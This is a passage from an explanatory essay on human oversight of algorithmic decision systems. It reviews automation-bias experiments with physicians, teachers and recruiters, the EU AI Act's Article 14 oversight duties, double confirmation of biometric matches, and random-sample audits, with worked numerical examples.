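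A plausible reason is that a person can't tell from an explanation alone whether the answer is right. In Recchia and colleagues' study, even doing their own research made freelancers more confident in a model's wrong answers. With feedback, a reader could learn that a certain kind of explanation often accompanies a mistake. Sánchez also raises the concern that fluent language may convey more confidence than an answer deserves, though none of the studies Sánchez reviewed tested this directly.

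The evidence for this benefit of feedback is thin. The estimate for explanations with feedback rests on 24 results, and its interval includes zero. Across all studies, the data were only 2.4 times as likely if feedback mattered as if it did not, which is weak support. No study assigned feedback at random, so studies with feedback may have had better results for other reasons, such as easier tasks. However, the direction of the effect stayed the same when Berger and colleagues accounted, one at a time, for the other study characteristics in the original meta-analysis. The true benefit of feedback might also be larger than estimated, because most studies reported only an average over the whole session, including the early cases, before anyone could have learned much.

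Jessica Hullman, Alex Kale and Jason Hartline make a more basic criticism in *Underspecified human decision experiments considered harmful* (2025). As Berger and colleagues summarise it, many experiments don't give participants enough information for even a perfect reasoner to find the right answer. Suppose an experimenter says a program is "90% accurate" but gives neither the base rate nor the harm from each kind of mistake. A participant who follows the program and one who doubts it may both be reasoning well, so the experimenter can't call either biased.

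This criticism weakens claims about why people with AI advice made mistakes, but it doesn't change how many they made. If people with advice got 69% right and the AI alone got 73%, the AI did better in that experiment, whatever the participants knew. The criticism also applies much less to the students in Esponda's study, who had every figure they needed.

### Physicians and a program that stops working

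Overseers must also notice when a good program fails. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students judge whether 40 recorded heart sounds were normal, with recommendations from a program. The researchers told them that the program had been right 96% of the time in earlier tests. Its recommendations were then right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the screen also showed a picture of a heartbeat from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

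Half of the physicians saw the recommendation first. The other half had to give their own judgment before seeing it and could then change their answer. Designers often propose this second procedure to keep people from simply adopting a program's answer.

The physicians' accuracy fell with the program's, from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they did worse than the program alone. Later they did better than the program but worse than physicians did without it. Judging first didn't help, as physicians who did so got 52% right in the last block, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance, so the trial doesn't prove that judging first does harm, but it is evidence against the expectation that judging first would protect people from a failing program.

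The physicians who judged first did not get worse at judging on their own, but their self-confidence fell sooner than their trust in the program. After the trial, only 6 of the 48 mentioned without being asked that the program had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

The program's advertised accuracy of 96% may explain much of this. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time without help, and her errors are independent of the program's. If the program is as accurate as advertised, she will disagree with it in about 22% of cases. She will be right in 3.2% of all cases and the program in 19.2%, so the program will be right in about six of every seven disagreements. It is then reasonable for her to change her answer when they disagree, and having written it down first gives her no reason to keep it.

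A longer record should have changed her mind. In the last block, where the program was always wrong, she would disagree with it about eight times in ten. With a working program, eight or more disagreements in ten would happen less than once in 5,000 blocks, so the failure was easy to detect from a count of disagreements. In the third block, where the program was right half of the time, she would disagree about five times in ten. That would happen by chance with a working program about once in 20 blocks, so the failure was harder to detect from the count, at least for one person with ten recordings.

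A hospital could keep that count across all its physicians. They would have to judge before seeing the program's answer, or the hospital wouldn't know what they had thought without it. Judging first may therefore help detect a failing program even if it doesn't improve the individual decision. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to notice such changes.

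The trial exaggerates some of the difficulty. Real programs rarely go from 90% to 0% within 40 cases, and physicians normally have more information about a patient than a heart sound. The mismatched pictures in the last block may have confused people as well as warned them. But real failures may be subtler than those in the trial, and overseers may be more tired.

### Which remedy suits which error

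| Remedy | Where it helped | Where it failed or remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Results one at a time | People who had no firm answer yet | People confident in a wrong answer, and physicians who chose whom to treat |
| Telling people that they are wrong | Students who had ignored the base rate | Only possible if someone knows the right answer |
| A running summary | Students with and without the figures | May mislead if it covers only the cases that people chose to check |
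| High stakes | Mistakes that a second look exposes | Base-rate problems in percentages |
| Counts | People who are good with numbers | Most people still get the answer wrong |
| Explanations | Perhaps, when people also get feedback | Without feedback, people with AI did worse than the better of the two |
| Judging before seeing the program's answer | Could reveal a failing program if someone counts disagreements | Did not protect physicians from wrong recommendations |

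Feedback also teaches some things much faster than others. A caseworker who thinks a flagged case has a 90% chance of being fraud needs only a short record to learn that she is wrong. About 3 of her first 20 flags will be right, which would be practically impossible if the true rate were 90%.

Learning when to overrule a good program takes much longer. If the program errs in 2% of cases, a reviewer who is told the outcome of every case will see only 20 errors in 1,000, and those may have little in common. The typical experiment in Berger's reanalysis had 30 cases, in which such a program would make fewer than one error on average. An organisation could collect past errors and have reviewers practise on them. It would also have to show reviewers how rare errors are in ordinary work, or they might object to far too many correct outputs after the training.

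## The European Union's duty of human oversight

Organisations mostly decide for themselves whether to train overseers or give them feedback, but many in the European Union will soon be legally required to arrange human oversight. Article 14 of the AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets out the main duty, which applies to "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of regulated products, and systems for sensitive uses such as education, credit scoring, asylum and criminal proceedings. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites the European Commission's estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

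### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it stands after an amendment in July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The aim, in paragraph 2, is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. Under paragraph 3, the amount of oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. Paragraph 4 lists five things that overseers must be able to do. If the benefits agency's fraud program were high-risk, they might look like this:

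| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions | She sees that flags have doubled since Monday |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that people tend to accept flags too readily |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She knows that 15% of flags are right |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output | She clears a flagged claimant |
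| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | She halts the program until someone has repaired it |

The duty is to enable people to do these things "as appropriate and proportionate". Except for certain biometric systems, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every output. An agency could apparently comply by having staff monitor a program and step in when necessary.

Clause (c) may be the hardest to meet. To know what share of flags are right, the overseer needs the program's error rates from the company that built it and the base rate from her own agency. Article 14 doesn't mention base rates, so a company might think it had done enough by explaining what a flag means and how the program produced it.

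### Who owes what, and from when

The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that under Article 26(2) the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. A provider that breaches its duties risks a substantial fine.

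The duty of human oversight does not apply yet. The 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

### Why a second confirmation may add little

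Paragraph 5 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that recognize wanted people's faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

Suppose cameras scan 100,000 passers-by, correctly recognise 10 wanted people and wrongly match 100 others. Two people check the matches, and each accepts 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the false ones. If their errors were independent, the second person would accept only 4 of the 20 false matches that the first accepted.

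But the system matched those 100 people because they look like someone on its list, and the resemblance may also mislead the people confirming the matches. Suppose 20 of the 100 are close lookalikes, and each confirmer accepts a close lookalike 80% of the time but accepts any of the other 80 people only 5% of the time. One confirmer still accepts 20 false matches (16 + 4), but now two confirmers both accept about 13.

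| Who confirms | Correct matches left | False matches left | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| One person | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| Two people with independent errors | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| Two people who find the same lookalikes convincing | 8 | 13 | 38% |
| The same two, if the second copies the first half of the time | 9 | 17 | 34% |

An officer who treats the two confirmations as separate evidence would put the chance of a correct match at 67% instead of 38%, an example of signal dependence neglect. When the first verdict might sway the second, the European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) recommends having two people judge in parallel, without knowing each other's verdicts. This prevents copying, but both people can still be fooled by the same lookalike. The second person would add more by checking something else, such as an identity document.

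### Whether awareness is enough

Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They object that making people aware of automation bias does little about its causes. These include screen design, which the provider controls, and workload, training and the social environment, which depend largely on the deployer. Yet only the provider has an explicit duty to make overseers aware of the bias, and it might think a sentence in the manual is enough.

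The duty is also hard to enforce, because awareness is a state of mind and a single decision seldom shows that someone relied too much on a program. Even a long record can be ambiguous. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that users of RisCanvi, a program that predicts reoffending by prisoners in Catalonia, agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its positive predictions are right. Staff could agree this often without trusting the program blindly, because agreeing is usually correct if most prisoners get a low-risk rating and don't reoffend. An investigator would need to know how often staff agreed with high-risk ratings.

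Sometimes there is no agreed right answer against which to judge an overseer's decision. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring program whose provider considers it fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If the program selects 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men, the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. An overseer might still accept the result, because selecting one more woman would make the rates equal and EU discrimination law doesn't bind the overseer to the provider's formula.

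One reply to this criticism is that Article 14 requires more than awareness. Paragraph 1 requires effective oversight, and Laux and Ruschemeier themselves argue that a measure which fails to make people aware doesn't meet that standard. The deployer's duty to support overseers could also include giving them a reasonable workload. These readings would fill much of the gap if the courts accepted them. A law for many sectors can hardly set the right caseload for each, so Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI. Testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias would be the most thorough check, but they expect lawmakers to find that too expensive to require everywhere.

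The focus on automation bias could also make overseers object too often. In the earlier example, a reviewer who spotted half of a program's errors and objected to 1% of its correct outputs roughly broke even when the program erred in 2% of cases. If a warning about automation bias led her to spot 60% of the errors but object to 3% of the correct outputs, she would fix 12 errors in every 1,000 cases and introduce about 29. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this risk because they care more about keeping decisions in human hands than about avoiding human error.

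The duty may not apply to some systems on the list of sensitive uses. A provider can decide that such a system poses no significant risk, for example because it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias could make that review ineffective, yet the duty to address the bias wouldn't apply.

### Recruiters and lenders with a discriminating program

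*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission, tested whether overseers correct a program that discriminates. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They used the results to train programs that predict who would be a good worker or borrower. The "fair" programs ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" ones used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

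In 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The researchers randomly assigned each professional a fair program, a generic program or no program, and paid them according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told those with the generic program that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

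Participants followed the generic program as readily as the fair one. Without a program, they favoured women. With the fair program that preference disappeared, and with the generic program they favoured men. The generic program also led them to disfavour Italians. Oversight therefore failed to prevent discrimination, even though participants had received an explicit warning.

Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless conclude that participants were too reluctant to use the programs. Even when a program graded one applicant two points higher overall, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. So a program can make people's decisions discriminatory even when they ignore most of its recommendations. Telling these professionals to rely on it less might have reduced the discrimination, but would also have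 led them to use even less of its useful information.

The payment scheme may have discouraged participants from correcting the generic program, because it rewarded performance and not fairness. Real employers may create similar incentives. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the program. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that checks by individuals need support from the whole organisation, including regular monitoring of outcomes.

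Overseers don't always fail in this way. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), the shortlists recruiters chose from a program's recommendations were fairer by gender than the recommendations alone. On a scale where higher is fairer, the recommendations scored at most 0.70 and the shortlists about 0.8. Shortlists were fairer still when recruiters ran their own searches after seeing the recommendations. Whether oversight reduces discrimination evidently depends on both the overseers' preferences and the program's biases.

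### Teachers who check a wrong mark

In the hiring experiment, a program changed both the advice and its apparent source. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) varied only the source in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, a study in PNAS Nexus. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's work with a mark of 5 out of 10 and said that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI system. The work deserved 8 in one version and 2 in the other. Teachers also had a list of which answers were right and wrong, so they could easily work out the correct mark.

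| | Average distance from the correct mark, "colleague" | Average distance, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 was too harsh (correct mark 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 5 was too lenient (correct mark 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

A teacher who left the mark at 5 would have been 3 points off. Teachers therefore corrected about half of a harsh error on average, and slightly less when they thought the mark came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label made the remaining error 22% larger, after adjusting for differences between teachers. Without that adjustment, the difference is about 14%. The label made no significant difference for lenient marks, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks.

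The paper attributes the effect to teachers thinking the AI more competent when it was harsh. This explanation is doubtful, because teachers also rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions. They gave these ratings after choosing their mark, so some may have been justifying that choice. The effect seemed strongest among younger teachers and those confident with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain. A school shouldn't assume that the teachers keenest to use AI will oversee it best.

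The study tests oversight under unusually easy conditions, with one piece of work and the answers already checked. Teachers still left half of the error in place, which is a larger problem than the effect of the label. A warning about automation bias might reduce the extra deference to an AI, but it wouldn't stop teachers from anchoring on a colleague's mark.

### Acceptance, accountability and dignity

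Lawmakers may want human oversight even when it doesn't make decisions more accurate, partly because people may refuse to use a program they can't overrule. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) had 292 people, mostly university students in Zurich, predict how American pupils had done in a maths test. Participants chose between an algorithm's recommendations and another person's, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. Some had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while others could adjust it.

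| | Had to accept the recommendation | Could adjust it |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the algorithm | 66% | 73% |
| Average error, in percentile points | 17.4 | 18.0 |
| Confidence in their predictions (out of 100) | 41 | 48 |

The right to adjust made the algorithm more popular and the predictions slightly worse, yet participants felt more confident. They adjusted 60% of the worst recommendations and 64% of the others, and made smaller changes to the worst ones. This isn't surprising, because they saw only the facts the algorithm had used and so couldn't tell when a pupil had done much worse than his profile suggested. Overseers with their own information, such as Allegheny's screeners, might do better.

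Wider use of a program can be worth some loss of accuracy, depending on what people would use instead. Suppose 66% of staff use a program with an average error of 17.4 points when they can't adjust it, and 73% use it with an error of 18.0 when they can. Letting them adjust it then reduces the overall error only if the staff who don't use the program are off by more than about 24 points on average. In the experiment, the alternative was as accurate as the algorithm, so wider use brought no benefit.

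Oversight should also ensure that someone is answerable for a decision. Green warns that it can instead shift blame from the people who chose a system to the people who operate it. He describes the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a false match by a face-recognition system. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but others had chosen the system.

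An overseer can reasonably answer for a decision only if she could have changed it in practice. If she couldn't, naming her as responsible mainly provides someone to blame. The European Data Protection Supervisor describes a Polish program that sorted job seekers into three groups to decide how much support each person got. Advisers could formally overrule it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or forbade overruling. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients, performance targets rewarded staff for issuing many debt notices.

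Oversight can also protect dignity, which concerns how an institution treats a person and not only whether it reaches the right result. Green cites research in which people found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising, and argues that officials should be able to respond to individual circumstances. Some of the Greek teachers made the same point. One asked how to mark a child who would be married off at 12 if she had to repeat the year. Considering the child's situation might be right even though it makes the mark a less accurate measure of her work. A reviewer can consider such circumstances only if she has time to learn about the case and permission to depart from the rule.

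Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions for contracts, consent and laws that provide safeguards. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether an automated score had in practice determined whether someone got a loan. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision could count as automated even if a bank employee had the power to reject the score and the provider and deployer had met their oversight duties under the AI Act.

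### Evidence before use

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that they largely assume people can oversee the algorithms. He proposes instead that an agency be required to publish a written justification before adopting a program for an important decision, and that it not use the program until the public or an elected body has reviewed and approved it.

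The agency would first show that the use isn't one that society should ban outright, as Green thinks it should ban face recognition by the police. It would then consider how far the decision needs individual discretion and how trustworthy the program is:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy program | Mostly or only people, with the program used only where research shows a benefit | Only people |
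| More trustworthy program | Mostly or only the program | Mostly or only people, with the program used only where research shows a benefit |

If people are to work with the program, the agency would also need evidence that they can oversee it as planned. Green suggests starting with cheap experiments on members of the public, then testing the staff who would do the job and monitoring them once the program is in use. As an example of an approval process, he cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report and get the council's consent before using surveillance technology.

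This plan would have exposed some of the problems in the hiring experiment before they harmed any real applicant. But laboratory results don't always hold in practice, as the differences between bail judges and child-protection screeners suggest. Tests before use can also miss rare errors, and elected councillors may approve a weak report. A more basic objection is that Green asks for proof from agencies that want to use a program but defaults to human decisions when the evidence is unclear. If the existing decisions are poor, as most bail judges' seem to have been, waiting for proof also does harm. A fairer comparison would require the same evidence about how well people decide now.

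The EDPS also recommends public evaluation and approval before use. Its advice isn't legally binding, but it gives more practical guidance on daily work. The EDPS says overseers need a way to intervene, enough information, real authority and the intention to protect the people affected. Organisations should give them adequate time, examples of the system's failures to practise on, and assurance that nobody will punish them for overruling the system. The EDPS also says that oversight can't make up for a defective system. Some of its suggestions have weaker support, such as having overseers judge a case before they see the output, which didn't protect physicians from a failing program. It also recommends explanations, though it acknowledges that they can increase over-reliance.

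### Auditing random samples

The EDPS recommends outside audits of both systems and their overseers. If a program makes many decisions, auditors can check a random sample. Suppose a program decides 100,000 claims a year and gets 2% wrong. A reviewer who checked every claim, caught 80% of the errors and overturned 10% of the correct decisions would fix 1,600 decisions and spoil 9,800. An auditor who checked a random sample of 2,000 claims perfectly would find about 40 errors and could put the error rate between roughly 1.4% and 2.6%.

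The auditor has to be more accurate than the reviewer, however. With the reviewer's rates she would report 32 real errors and 196 false ones, making the program's error rate look like 11.4% instead of 2%. If the agency knew both of her rates, it could correct the estimate:

true error rate = (reported rate − wrong objections) ÷ (errors spotted − wrong objections) = (11.4% − 10%) ÷ (80% − 10%) = 2%

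The correction is sensitive to small errors. If the agency believed she objected to 9% of correct decisions instead of 10%, the corrected figure would be 3.4%. It would be better to have several people examine each sampled case thoroughly, which an agency can do for 2,000 cases but not for 100,000.

A purely random sample can also miss problems in small groups. Suppose a group makes up 5% of claimants and the program errs in 6% of their cases. A sample of 2,000 claimants would include about 100 from the group, with about 6 errors. From those cases, an auditor could conclude only that the group's error rate was between about 2% and 13%. Checking 1,000 of the group's cases would narrow the range to 4.5–7.5%. The EDPS advises auditors to make sure samples represent different groups, and to check more cases where the risk is high or the program is unsure.

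The main objection to an audit is that it does little for most of the people the program has wronged. In the example, it finds 40 wrong decisions and leaves about 1,960 in place, and the EDPS adds that harm may already have occurred by the time anyone looks. The agency can use the findings to repair the program, which helps future claimants, but no human has decided the case of anyone outside the sample. For many important decisions, Article 22 of the GDPR would therefore still require more than an audit, unless an exception applies.

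A right to appeal to a person would answer part of this objection. Suppose all 2,000 errors are wrongful refusals. If half of those claimants appeal, along with 4,000 people whom the program rightly refused, one appeal in five is justified. The reviewer who would have spoiled far more cases than she fixed now corrects 800 wrongful refusals and wrongly reverses 400 correct ones. She can also hear about each claimant's circumstances, which an auditor of finished files can't do.

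Appeals don't help people who don't realise that the decision was wrong or who can't cope with the procedure. In this example there are 1,000 such people. An audit can estimate their number and show which groups they belong to, and the agency can then reopen those groups' cases without waiting for complaints.
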